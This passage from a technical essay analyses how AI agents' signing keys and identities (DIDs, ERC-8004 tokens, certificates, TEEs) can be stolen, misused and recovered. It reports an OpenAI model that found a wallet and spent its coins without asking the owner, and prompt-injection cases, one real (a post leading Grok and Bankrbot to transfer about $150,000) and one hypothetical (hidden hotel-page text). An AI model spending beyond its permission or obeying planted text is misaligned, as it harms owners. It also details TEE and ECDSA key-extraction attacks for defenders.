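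The same flaw in software for creating agent keys could affect thousands of agents at once. An on-chain registry would help an attacker by publishing a list of addresses to check. The attacker computes each possible key and its address once, then compares that address with the whole list, so more agents hardly increase the work. Guessable keys can be a problem for CAs too, as the eMudhra case showed.

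### Platforms that hold credentials for many agents

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* attributes this to a missing access rule. The founder had built the site with AI and said he hadn't written any of the code himself.

The database contained 1.5 million API tokens, one for each registered agent, and about 35,000 email addresses. With an agent's token, an attacker could post and send messages as that agent. An attacker could also read the agents' private messages, some of which contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys. Moltbook's team made the first fix within two hours of hearing from Wiz and the last about an hour and a half later. Wiz reports no financial loss, but another researcher had found the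 same flaw independently, so criminals could have found it too.

The credentials Moltbook exposed were bearer tokens, not signing keys. If each agent had logged in with a DID by signing a nonce, Moltbook would have needed to store only the agents' DIDs, which wouldn't let an intruder log in. An intruder could still have read the OpenAI keys in the messages. An intruder who could also change the database could have edited posts directly or attached a new DID to someone else's account. If Moltbook had kept the agents' private keys for them, the database might have exposed those instead of tokens.

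In the other cases, the attacker got the secret from the agent's side, where a DID login still needs a private key.

| Case | Secrets exposed | Would DID logins have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Public recovery phrases (2026) | Signing keys | No, anyone could compute the keys |
| OpenClaw infostealer (2026) | A signing key and a token | No, the malware could have copied a DID key from the same folder |
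| solana/web3.js (2024) | Signing keys | No, the malicious code ran where the software used its keys |
| MemOS (2026) | Tokens and SSH keys | Partly, by leaving fewer tokens to steal |
| Leaking skills (2026) | Mostly tokens and passwords, at least one signing key | Partly, if skills never handled the private key |
| Milk Sad (2023) | Signing keys | No, the attacker could guess them |
| Moltbook (2026) | Tokens | Yes, a copied DID would not have let anyone log in |

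DIDs can also concentrate the risk of theft in one key. An agent with accounts at 20 services might have a separate token for each. If it uses the same DID key everywhere instead, the operator has only one secret to protect, but a thief who gets it can log in to all 20 accounts.

### Harmful requests signed with an unstolen key

An agent can misuse its private key even if nobody steals it. In May 2026, an attacker used a message on the social network X to trick two agents into giving away cryptocurrency. The agents were Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to users on X, and Bankrbot, which carries out crypto transactions on request. Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, had automatically set up a wallet for Grok's account.

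An attacker's message led Grok to post a reply that Bankrbot treated as an instruction to pay. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr itself signed the transfer, which sent the attacker three billion tokens worth about $174,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that nobody had compromised a private key. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) estimates the amount at $150,000 to $200,000. About 80% of the money later came back.

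According to Bankr's founder, nobody at xAI managed the wallet, and Grok's X account had complete control of it. Anyone who could influence Grok's posts could try to spend its money. A DID alone wouldn't have prevented the transfer, which already carried a valid signature from the right wallet. Bankrbot could have required Grok to sign payment orders with a DID key, but this would have helped only if Grok's software signed deliberate orders and not ordinary replies. If it signed every post automatically, the harmful post would also have had a valid signature.

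The same could happen to Maria if a hotel's web page contains hidden text telling agents to choose the most expensive room and pay a deposit to another company. If her agent follows these instructions, it signs the payment with its own operational key. The recipient looks up the DID, finds the right key and sees a valid mandate from Maria. Her spending limit caps the loss, but every payment below the limit goes through. Otsuka and colleagues describe the underlying problem, which is that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

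An agent can also misuse a key without an attacker. In the Sepolia case, the OpenAI model found the wallet and decided on its own to use it. OpenAI warned in its report on the incident, which Grigera Naón quotes, that a model may decide an action is harmless and take it without asking the account's owner. An agent that reasons this way about its own operational key could sign a purchase that Maria never approved.

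An attacker who misuses a key through the agent usually has less freedom than one who steals it. Each harmful request has to get past the agent, and the operator can stop the agent or change its instructions. A stolen key keeps working on the thief's machine even after the agent shuts down. If Maria disputes a booking, the hotel can't tell from the signature whether a thief signed it, an attacker tricked the agent into signing it, or she changed her mind.

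## What can a thief do with the key, and can the owner recover?

What a thief can do depends on which key they have. If a thief copies the operational key of Maria's agent, Maria can remove that key and keep the same DID. A thief who copies her administrative key can remove her control of the DID.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What ends the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Operational key | Sign as the agent, within its mandate | The owner removes the key |
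| User's delegating key | Write new mandates for any agent | The user removes the key from her own DID document |
| did:ethr owner's key | Take over the identity or destroy it | The owner has to act before the thief does |
| ERC-8004 owner's key | Take the agent's token and its ratings | The owner has to act before the thief does |
| Issuer's key | Invent credentials about anybody | Verifiers stop accepting the key |
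| Registry's upgrade key | Change any agent's record | Verifiers stop using the registry |

With the operational key, a thief can log in to the agent's accounts and spend up to the limit in Maria's mandate. In Xu and colleagues' AgentDID, agents also use this key to request credentials, so a thief could collect new ones in the agent's name. Those credentials stop working when Maria removes the key from the DID document, because the holder has to sign each verifier's challenge with a key in the current document. The thief could also sign a mandate for a sub-agent of their own. After Maria removes the key, a shop that checks the current document will reject that mandate, but a shop that checks the document as it stood on the mandate's date may accept it.

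In ERC-8004, the nearest equivalent is the key for the agentWallet. A thief can sign with it and take any money in the wallet. The owner can then appoint another wallet or clear the entry by calling unsetAgentWallet, and Quicknode advises verifiers to treat an agent without a wallet as having no authorised signer. But the agentWallet defaults to the owner's own address. If the owner never changes it, the same key controls the wallet and the token, so a thief who copies that key from the agent's machine can take the token too.

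A thief could do more damage with Maria's personal key than with the agent's, because she signs mandates with it. The thief could write a new mandate for any agent and choose the limit. Her existing 200-euro limit wouldn't help, since it applies only to the mandate that contains it. She couldn't revoke the forged mandates one by one, because the thief decides which status list they refer to, if any. She would have to remove the key from her own DID document, which would also invalidate her genuine mandates. Until shops noticed the change, only her bank's limits would cap the loss.

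An issuer faces the same problem on a larger scale, because every honest customer needs a new credential once verifiers stop accepting the stolen key. A thief with a registry's upgrade key could rewrite the records of every agent on that chain and install code that locks out the registry's real owner.

### Taking over a did:ethr identity

Suppose Maria's DID is did:ethr:*A*, where *A* is her Ethereum address, and her agent logs in with the delegate address *D*. A thief has copied the private key for *A*.

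1. From *A*, the thief calls changeOwner(*A*, *T*), where *T* is the thief's address. The contract looks up the owner of *A*, finds that it is *A* itself, and accepts the call.
2. From *T*, the thief calls revokeDelegate(*A*, "sigAuth", *D*). The agent's next login fails.
3. From *T*, the thief calls addDelegate(*A*, "sigAuth", *X*, 31536000). Software with the key for *X* can now log in as Maria's agent for a year.
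4. Maria notices and calls changeOwner(*A*, *M*) to move the identity to a new address of her own. The contract finds that the owner is *T* and rejects the call, because it came from *A*. If the transaction reached the chain, she still pays the fee.
5. The hotel looks up did:ethr:*A*. The document lists *T* as the controller and *X* as a delegate, so the thief's signatures pass and Maria's fail.

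Signing the instruction and asking a service to submit it wouldn't help Maria, because the contract also checks such signatures against the current owner. ERC-1056 specifies no recovery function and gives no administrator power over other people's identities. Ethereum's users reversed the theft from The DAO through a change that split the chain, but they are unlikely to do that for one traveller's booking agent.

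The thief could also deactivate the DID by setting its owner to the zero address. Under the *ETHR DID Method Specification*, this is permanent, so neither Maria nor the thief could restore it.

If Maria discovers the theft before the thief acts, she can keep the identity with one call to changeOwner, and the thief's later call will fail as hers did in step 4. But both send transactions from the same account, and Ethereum numbers each account's transactions. A thief who sees her transaction waiting can send another with the same number and a higher fee, and validators will usually include that one instead. Maria can reduce this risk by using a service that delivers her transaction without showing it to the whole network first.

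A blockchain gives better protection against theft of a retired key. Without a shared record, Maria could sign a statement that key *B* replaces key *A*, and a thief who later obtained *A* could sign one naming *X* instead. Both signatures would be valid. Educated Guesswork's *On Blockchains/Ledgers and Identity Systems* argues that settling the order of such statements is the one essential service a ledger provides here. If the ledger already records Maria's change from *A* to *B*, a thief who obtains *A* can't use it to alter that record.

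The stolen key could still be useful on another chain. Every address is its own owner until somebody changes the entry, and Maria changed it on only one chain. Verifiers therefore shouldn't treat did:ethr identifiers with the same address on two chains as the same identity.

After a takeover, Maria can create a new DID and contact the parties that relied on the old one. She has to convince each of them separately that she is Maria, without the key she previously used to prove it. Her bank can then revoke the credential that names the old DID and issue another, and the hotel can move her account. The thief keeps the old DID, but it loses much of its usefulness.

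### Stealing an ERC-8004 agent and its ratings

A thief with the owner's key can transfer the token for the airline's booking agent, say token 22, to another address. The contract then clears the agentWallet, but the thief can set a new one in a second transaction. The thief can also link the token to a registration file that sends customers to a different service, which inherits the airline's ratings.

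A thief may not need the owner's key to take an agent. Ethereum's earlier draft describes operators as accounts that can manage an agent, for example by updating its registration file, but under ERC-721 an operator can also transfer the token. If a company makes an employee's account an operator so that the employee can edit descriptions, anyone who steals that account's key can take the agent.

The domain check doesn't detect the theft, because the file on booking.example lists the registry and the agentId but not the token's owner. The thief can keep booking.example in the new registration file, add another service address, and still pass the check. The airline should immediately remove the file from booking.example, which it can do because the thief controls the token but not the website.

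The airline can't delete or revoke the ratings. Only the reviewer can revoke a rating, and this marks it as revoked but doesn't erase it. But Xiong and colleagues note that anyone can attach a response to a rating, so the airline could post a warning under each one. It could also give the stolen agent a bad rating, since the contract's ban on rating one's own agent no longer applies to the airline. A hotel that reads only the average wouldn't see the warnings, and one bad rating on a scale of 0 to 100 would hardly change the average of an agent with hundreds of ratings.

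A careful hotel can spot the theft in the event history, where a transfer is followed by a new wallet and a new link. Quicknode suggests that clients save a hash of a registration file they trust and compare later versions with it. These warnings could disappear under Ethereum's *ERC-8217*, a proposal that binds an agent to another NFT. Whoever owns that other NFT controls the agent, so a thief could take the agent by stealing the NFT. The owner recorded in the ERC-8004 registry would stay the same, so a hotel that watches only that registry would see no transfer.

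One theft can affect many agents. Xiong and colleagues found an address on BNB Smart Chain that had received 3,200 agents at registration and one on Ethereum that had received 2,500. They couldn't identify who held either address. If a single private key controls such an address, a thief who copies the key could take every agent the address still holds.

Concordium, another blockchain, has its own version of the identity registry, which records each agent's status and includes a call for revoking agents. An owner who acts in time could use this call to shut down an agent. But if only the current owner can make the call, the original owner can't use it after a thief has moved the token.

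### When the owner loses a key

Losing a key is less urgent than having it stolen, because the owner isn't racing a thief. If a machine breaks and the only copy of the agent's operational key is lost, Maria adds a new key and removes the old one. If she loses the administrative key of a did:ethr identity, she can no longer change the record, so she can't renew or revoke the agent's delegate entry. The agent keeps working until that entry expires, which is up to 90 days in the earlier example. Anyone who steals the agent's key before then can also use it until the entry expires.

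An ERC-8004 agent whose owner has lost the key can keep running, and customers can keep rating it. The agentWallet does not expire. If the token links to IPFS, the owner can never update the agent's description.

Keeping more copies of a key reduces the risk of losing it but gives thieves more places to look. Let *p* be the chance of losing each copy over some period and *q* the chance that a thief gets it, and assume that the copies are independent. With *n* copies, the chances are

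all lost: *pⁿ*

at least one stolen: 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

If, for illustration, *p* is 5% and *q* is 1%, keeping three copies cuts the chance of losing the key from 5% to about 0.01%, but raises the chance of theft from 1% to almost 3%. Many people keep all their copies in one place, where a single accident can destroy them all, so their risk of losing the key is higher than the formula gives.

### How a CA revokes a certificate

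The airline is in a better position if somebody steals the key for its web certificate. It creates a new key pair, passes the CA's domain check again and installs a new certificate, often within minutes. The thief can't stop this, because the stolen key gives no control over the domain.

The airline then asks the CA to revoke the old certificate. The ACME protocol also accepts a revocation request signed with the certificate's own private key, so a stranger who finds that key in published code can get the certificate revoked. By contrast, anyone who finds the owner's key for a did:ethr identity can use it to take over the identity.

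Under the rules in *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, evidence of a compromised private key is a ground for the certificate authority to revoke the certificate. The authority has 24 hours to do so in the most serious cases and five days in others, according to InfoGuard's *Certificate Revocation*. Short-lived certificates are exempt.

A revocation still has to reach the client. One method is OCSP, a protocol for asking the CA about a single certificate. Gable explains in a Mozilla mailing list exchange (Han and Gable, 2026, *Revocation method is missing by subCA*) that the CA has 24 hours from receiving a report of a compromised key to publish the revocation. Even after that, clients may reuse an earlier OCSP answer until it expires, which can be up to ten days after the CA signed it.

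Clients also differ in how they check for revocation. Chrome relies mainly on a selective list of revoked certificates that Google compiles, while Firefox downloads a compressed record that covers far more. Many programs other than browsers don't check by default, including those built on the standard Python and Go libraries, which agents often use to connect. Clients that do ask the CA commonly accept the certificate if they get no answer, so an attacker who controls the network can get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the request.

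This is why the Web PKI increasingly relies on short lifetimes. BrandShelter's *SSL/TLS Certificate Lifetime Reduction* notes that the new schedule also shortens the time for which a CA may reuse an earlier domain check. This helps when an attacker has briefly controlled the airline's domain, because the attacker may be able to get more certificates after the airline recovers it, until the attacker's domain check expires.

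A CA can also revoke many certificates at once. Wilson (2025) presented a ballot in *VOTING PERIOD* that would require CAs to maintain a plan for mass revocation and test it every year, which Mozilla already required. If a flaw like Milk Sad exposed the keys of thousands of did:ethr owners, each owner would have to learn of the flaw and send a transaction before a thief did.

The same power can inconvenience customers who have done nothing wrong. SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) describes a mass revocation in April, after the CA found that its method of checking domains from several network locations didn't fully meet the rules. The CA had found no incorrect domain check and no sign of intrusion, but it still had to revoke and replace the affected certificates.

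### How long does a stolen key keep working?

A stolen operational key remains useful until the owner notices the theft, updates the record and the verifier sees the update. It also stops working if the key's entry or certificate expires first. The exposure window *W* is therefore

*W* = min(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃, *L*)

where *t*₁ is the detection time, *t*₂ the update time, *t*₃ the time for which a verifier may reuse stored data, and *L* the remaining lifetime of the entry or certificate. The table assumes that the owner notices the theft after 24 hours and that the hotel stores DID documents for an hour.

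| Record | Update time | Stored data | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| did:ethr delegate valid for 90 days, hotel reads final blocks | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 25¼ hours |
| 200-day certificate, client uses OCSP | Up to 24 hours | Up to 10 days | Up to 12 days |
| 200-day certificate, client doesn't check revocation | Not applicable | Not applicable | Up to 200 days |
| 160-hour certificate without revocation | Not applicable | Not applicable | Up to 160 hours |

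With a registry, nearly all of the window is detection time. If Maria takes a month to notice, the thief has a month and about an hour. A 160-hour certificate limits the damage even if she never notices. For a theft just after issue, the registry gives the shorter window only if she notices within

160 − 1¼ = 158¾ hours

or about six and a half days. OpenAI needed three months to discover that its research model had spent coins from somebody else's wallet, so it would be unwise to count on fast detection.

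A certificate's expiry stops a thief only if the server creates a new key at each renewal. If the server keeps the old key, a thief who has copied it can use it with the new certificate, because certificates are public. The operator also has to remove the thief's access to the machine, or the thief will copy the next key too.

Maria can get a similar limit from did:ethr by giving the agent a new key every week and setting each entry to expire after seven days. At AgentDID's estimate of about $0.89 for adding a key, this would cost about $46 a year, which is reasonable for an agent that manages a company's bookings but high for thousands of small agents.

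### Backdated signatures

Revoking a key stops new logins, but a thief can still use it to sign a new document with an old date. Suppose the thief copies the agent's key on 1 June and Maria revokes it on 10 June. In July, the thief signs a booking dated 20 March. If the hotel looks up the DID document as it stood in March, it finds the key and accepts the signature.

The *ETHR DID Method Specification* warns about this problem and recommends using old versions of a document only when the verifier can confirm when the signature was made and check whether the owner has revoked it. Software should also tell users that they may be relying on revoked data.

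A trusted timestamp solves most of the problem. When the hotel receives a booking *m* with the signature *s*, it computes

*h* = H(*m* ‖ *s*)

and sends *h* to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The service never sees the booking. The hotel could also put the hash on a blockchain, or combine thousands of hashes in a Merkle tree and publish only the root. Either way, it can later prove that the signature existed by a certain time. The thief can't get a timestamp from March in July unless the service cheats or somebody has stolen its key too.

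The hotel should compare the timestamp with the date of the theft, not the date of the revocation. The key was still in the document on 5 June, but either the agent or the thief could have signed with it that day. Maria may not know exactly when the thief copied the key, and she could claim an earlier date to get out of a booking she regrets. Timestamps can't settle that dispute, but they limit it to signatures made after the claimed theft.

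Proving who owned an old key is harder with did:web. Educated Guesswork points out that TLS doesn't give the hotel proof of what a web server sent, because both sides have the keys that protect the connection and either could have produced the record. If Maria changes the document, she can deny that the old key was ever hers. To prove that it was, the hotel would need an independent archive or a method with a signed history, such as did:webvh.

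The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors* gives the example of a purchasing agent that a company controls and one of its departments may operate. The agent may be allowed to request quotes but need separate approval to pay. An auditor might later have to work out what authority the agent had when it took each action. For this, the company would need dated copies of the mandate and its revocation status as well as the DID document.

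### Pre-rotation

Pre-rotation is designed to stop a thief with the current key from choosing the next one. KERI uses it as follows.

1. Maria creates two key pairs, *A* and *B*. She publishes the public key of *A* and a hash of the public key of *B*, and keeps *B* offline.
2. A thief steals the private key of *A* and tries to replace it with *X*. Verifiers compute H(*X*), see that it differs from the published H(*B*), and reject the change.
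3. Maria brings out *B* and creates another key pair, *C*. She publishes the public key of *B* together with H(*C*) and signs the change with *B*.
4. Verifiers compute H(*B*), see that it matches, and accept *B* as the current key. The thief's copy of *A* can no longer make signatures that they accept as current.

Each key in the log comes with a commitment to its successor:

(*A*, H(*B*)) → (*B*, H(*C*)) → (*C*, H(*D*))

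In did:webvh, the update keys, which are used to change the log, can be separate from the keys the agent uses to authenticate. Pre-rotation protects the update keys. An entry lists hashes of the next update keys under "nextKeyHashes", and a resolver rejects the following entry if the keys under its "updateKeys" don't match those hashes.

Pre-rotation also helps if an attacker computes the current private key from its public key, perhaps with a quantum computer. The attacker has only a hash of the next public key, and can't practically work out that key or its private key from the hash. When Maria reveals the next public key, the same log entry commits her to another hidden one.

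A thief who gets both *A* and *B* can carry out step 3 in Maria's place. Educated Guesswork therefore calls pre-rotation a partial solution, especially because many users will store all their keys in one place. An infostealer that copies the folder holding both keys defeats pre-rotation. If Maria loses *B*, she can never rotate again, so she also needs to back up a key she may not use for years.

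Retired keys can cause trouble too. Suppose Maria has moved on to *C*, and a thief finds old copies of *A* and *B*. The thief can go back to the start of the log and write a different continuation in which *B* leads to the thief's own key:

(*A*, H(*B*)) → (*B*, H(*X*)) → (*X*, H(*Y*))

Every hash and signature in the false version of Maria's log is valid. A hotel that has already seen her real log will notice the conflict, but a new hotel that receives only the false version won't. Witnesses can prevent this by refusing to approve a second continuation of the log, and a blockchain can prevent it by recording which continuation came first. Maria should also destroy retired signing keys, but she must keep the public keys for checking old signatures.

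Even with pre-rotation, a thief who steals a key the agent uses can sign in the agent's name until Maria discovers the theft and rotates the key.

### Guardians and multi-signature owners

ERC-1056 has no built-in pre-rotation, but the owner can be a contract with whatever rules Maria wants. According to the registry's documentation, *Ethereum DID Registry*, each identity has only one owner at a time, so sharing control requires such a contract. With a two-out-of-three multisig wallet, any two of Maria's three keys can change her record, so a thief who steals one key can't change it alone, and Maria can still change it if she loses one.

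The chances of a key being lost or stolen from the earlier example (5% and 1% for each key) show the difference.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing control | Chance that a thief gains control |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 1% |
| Three copies of one key | 0.01% | 3% |
| Two out of three different keys | 0.7% | 0.03% |

For the last row, the chance that at least two of three keys are lost is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

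and the same formula with *q* gives the chance of theft. The calculation again assumes that the keys are independent. Three keys on the same laptop would offer little more protection than one.

Guardians are people or companies that can replace Maria's key if enough of them agree, but have no role in everyday changes. She could choose her sister, a friend and a lawyer, and require any two of them to approve a replacement. They would have to check that the request came from her, for instance by meeting her in person, because an impostor could also claim to have lost a phone. Two guardians could also conspire to take control of her identity without her consent.

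The owner can also split a recovery key into shares with Shamir Secret Sharing. A chosen number of shares is enough to reconstruct the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. The people holding the shares don't need blockchain accounts. But someone has to reassemble the key on one machine to use it, and malware there could copy it. Guardians who each sign with their own key avoid this risk.

Companies can also limit each person's control over an identity. Blerify's *DID Controller* describes contracts that can control did:ethr identities with three levels of access, and only administrators have full control. A company could let an employee replace an agent's operational key without letting them transfer the identity to someone else.

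Maria has to set up any of these arrangements before a theft. Once a thief owns the did:ethr record, a new contract has no authority over it. For ERC-8004, she also has to transfer the token to the contract in advance. A company that leaves an ordinary key as an operator for the token would undo the protection.

### Time delays

A contract can delay important changes. If guardians ask to replace Maria's key, for example, the change might take effect after three days unless she cancels it. This protects her from dishonest guardians as long as she checks for alerts. But a thief with her current key could cancel every genuine recovery the guardians attempted. If the contract ignored cancellations from that key, the guardians could take the identity despite her objections.

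One compromise is to delay transfers of ownership but let a majority of guardians override the current key. A thief who asked for a transfer would have to wait, and the guardians could block it and appoint a new key. This works if Maria detects the theft and reaches the guardians before the delay *D* ends:

detection time + time to reach the guardians < *D*

With a three-day delay, she is safe if she notices on the first day and reaches them on the second, but if she is away for two weeks without her phone, the delay will end before she can stop the thief.

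Delays also slow the owner's response. If replacing the agent's operational key took three days, the 25¼-hour window in the earlier example would grow to 97¼ hours. The contract should therefore remove keys at once and delay only new keys and transfers. A thief with Maria's administrative key could then shut the agent out of its accounts but couldn't immediately log in with a new key. Maria would lose service for a while but keep the identity.

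For a lost key, the delay can be much longer. Nobody is misusing the identity, so a month's wait may be acceptable if it gives more time to detect a false claim.

### A recovery authority

None of these designs helps someone who has lost every key and has no guardians. Educated Guesswork argues that recovery then has to depend on human judgement. Somebody must be able to check evidence such as a passport or company records, then assign a new key without a signature from an old one.

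Such a person or organisation could also assign Maria's identity to somebody else by mistake, under pressure or for money. Educated Guesswork asks why a system with such an authority shouldn't use it for all key changes. The authority could give people readable names and certify their keys, as CAs already do for websites, and users wouldn't need to manage long chains of signatures.

But a recovery authority can be more limited than a CA. Maria could choose her own, make it wait a month before acting, and keep the right to cancel. If it failed, only the identities whose owners had appointed it would be at risk, whereas DigiNotar could certify almost any name on the web. These limits have to be in the contract's code, because a promise to use the power rarely wouldn't stop an intruder who stole the authority's key.

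Some agent owners already rely on a company in this way. Brickken's *Prepare ERC-8004 identity ownership transfer* documents a call used to move an agent's token from the company's custody to a wallet the customer controls. While Brickken holds the token, it could restore access for a customer who had lost a password, but it could also misuse the token or lose it to a thief. After the transfer, the customer alone bears the risks of lost access and theft.

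The Web PKI depends on a similar authority, the domain registrar, when the airline loses its domain account. The registrar can restore access after checking the airline's documents, and the airline can then get new certificates. In ERC-8004, the owner of an upgradeable registry could return a stolen token by installing new code. The standard sets no procedure for requesting this, and a registry owner who agreed to do it would have to decide which claims of theft were true.

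## How can an agent's key be protected?

Maria can stop malware from copying her agent's key by keeping the key in separate hardware. But malware that controls the agent can still get signatures from the hardware, so she also needs limits on what the agent may sign. The table compares five protections against three attacks: an infostealer that copies files, a malicious package that runs inside the agent's program, and hidden text that misleads the agent.

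| Protection | Infostealer | Malicious package | Hidden text | Works with a web certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware module or TPM, which signs without releasing the key | Stops it | Package can request signatures | No effect | Yes |
| Trusted execution environment, which shields a program from the rest of the machine | Stops it, unless the attacker breaks the environment | Stops copying if the package runs outside the environment | No effect by itself | Yes |
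| Threshold signing, which splits the key between machines | One part is useless alone | Package can request signatures | No effect by itself | Yes |
| Session key, which a smart contract limits | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Alongside one, for payments from a smart-contract account |
| Policy check or human approval before signing | Stops it if the key is on another machine | Blocks requests that break the rules | Blocks requests that break the rules | Yes |

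Most of these protections don't depend on the identity system, because the verifier receives an ordinary signature whether it finds the public key in a DID document, an on-chain registry or a certificate.

### Hardware modules and TPMs

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that creates private keys and signs with them but has no command for releasing them. Cloud companies rent access to HSMs. A trusted platform module (TPM) does a similar job for a single computer, and most modern laptops and servers have one. The agent's program sends either module the hash of a message and gets back a signature. An infostealer took an OpenClaw user's signing key from a folder, but it could not have copied the key if one of these modules had held it.

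An intruder on the agent's machine can also send hashes to be signed, as DigiNotar's intruder did, but only until Maria shuts the machine down. The intruder can't save signatures for later logins, because each login needs a fresh nonce, but could sign a mandate and use it later. Maria should therefore remove the key from the DID document after a break-in, even if the key never left the chip.

TPMs are slow. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, cites measurements of about 550 milliseconds for a physical TPM to produce a signed report on its machine, and 300 for a virtual one run by a cloud provider. At the first speed, an agent could get

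1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8 signatures a second

This delay hardly matters for a login that takes 6.5 seconds, as in the AgentDID tests, but it would slow down an agent that signs every tool call. The agent could instead use the TPM once to approve an ordinary software key for ten minutes. A thief who copied the software key would have at most ten minutes to use it.

TPMs also support only certain signature schemes, and most lack the secp256k1 curve that Ethereum accounts use. Maria could list a TPM key in a did:webvh document, but for an Ethereum account she would need an HSM that supports the curve or a smart-contract account that accepts another kind of signature.

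### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer's main processor. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks other software, including the operating system, from reading it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that TEEs separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's older SGX protects smaller programs.

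A hardware security module (HSM) signs any hash that an authorised program sends, whereas a trusted execution environment (TEE) can also run the code that decides what to sign. Maria could tie a key to that code.

1. The processor hashes the program as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The program creates a key pair inside the TEE and asks for a report that contains the measurement, the hash of its public key and a nonce from Maria.
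3. The processor signs the report with an attestation key, which the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. Maria checks the manufacturer's certificates, compares the measurement with that of the code she approved, and adds the public key to the agent's DID document.

If somebody changes the program, the measurement also changes, and Maria can refuse the new key. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from August 2026, cautions that attestation proves which code loaded, not that the code is correct. A language model inside a TEE will follow instructions hidden on a hotel's web page as readily as one outside. It is safer to put a small signing program with fixed rules in the TEE and leave the model outside.

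### Physical attacks on TEEs

Researchers published four attacks in 2025 and 2026 that use an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between a server's memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Reads protected data |
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracts an Intel SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes |
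| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracts keys from Intel and AMD systems |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Forges an Intel TDX measurement |

The Battering RAM figure comes from KU Leuven, the university where part of the team works. The WireTap figures come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. According to the post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes.

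The first three attacks exploit the fact that these TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext:

*C* = E(memory key, address, data)

An attacker who records the traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without knowing the memory key. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how the researchers built a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to simple values. This is dangerous for ECDSA, the signature scheme of Ethereum accounts, because each signature (*r*, *s*) uses a secret random number *k*. If the attacker can work out *k* from the memory traffic, a single signature on a message with hash *h* reveals the private key:

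*sk* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) / *r* mod *n*

where *n* is a fixed number belonging to the curve. Intel's attestation keys use ECDSA too, and Sakurai notes that Intel's design holds them in main memory. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a report about any program. The Ritual employee's post says the TEE.fail team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and that it passed Intel's standard check at the highest trust level.

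The *DDRop* attack (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the processor's inability to tell whether encrypted memory is current. An interposer causes an error when the processor writes to memory and then blocks the memory module's warning. The module discards the write, and the processor later reads the old data as if it were new. On Intel TDX, the attacker uses this to gain control of the tables that assign memory to virtual machines. The attacker can then start a virtual machine with a backdoor and replace its measurement with that of a legitimate program.

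If a service releases an agent's key to any machine that reports the approved measurement, an attacker's machine that forges the measurement would receive the key. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that TDX's optional, stronger integrity mode doesn't prevent this forgery, although it blocks their other attack, which reads a victim's memory. Parts for one attack device cost $159 when ten are built together, excluding development and assembly.

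In response to TEE.fail, Intel said its products are still not meant to withstand such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies had responded similarly to Battering RAM, according to SecurityWeek. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it. Sakurai argues that only a change to the processor's hardware can fix deterministic encryption, and that waiting for one isn't realistic in 2026.

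The makers' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where an outsider would struggle to reach a server unnoticed. It is harder to accept for a technology sold as protection from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the machines. It is also harder to accept for blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own TEE server, since the attacker may own the hardware. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test version of one such network and received the network's central secret.

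### Attacks that need no visit

Other attacks on TEEs need only control of a server's software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how an attacker can run code on outdated firmware to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, derive their attestation keys. The attacker can then use the secret to undermine attestation reports that show newer firmware. *Mior* (2026) redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, so that SEV-SNP starts without essential protections. A malicious host can then read and change a protected virtual machine or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers data that protected virtual machines leave in the processor's cache, a flaw to which AMD has assigned CVE-2026-40671.

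The connection to a TEE can also be a weak point. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of linking an attestation report to a TLS connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. Affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. An operator who sends an existing private key over such a connection could send it to the attacker. Creating the key inside the TEE avoids this, though the operator must still check that the public key came from the right machine.

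### Proving who has the machine

Since physical attacks require access to the server, a verifier may want to know who is guarding it. An ordinary attestation report shows that the chip is genuine but not where it is. In Sakurai's design, an organisation reads the unique number of each of its processors and signs a certificate for that number. The verifier checks the attestation report and then compares the processor's number with the one in the certificate. An attacker who copies the certificate to their own server will fail this check because their processor has a different number.

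The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX, 36% more than the ordinary check alone. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that Microsoft Azure already signs a statement that a machine is in its cloud, and that Google Cloud had no equivalent for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines, though one was reportedly in development.

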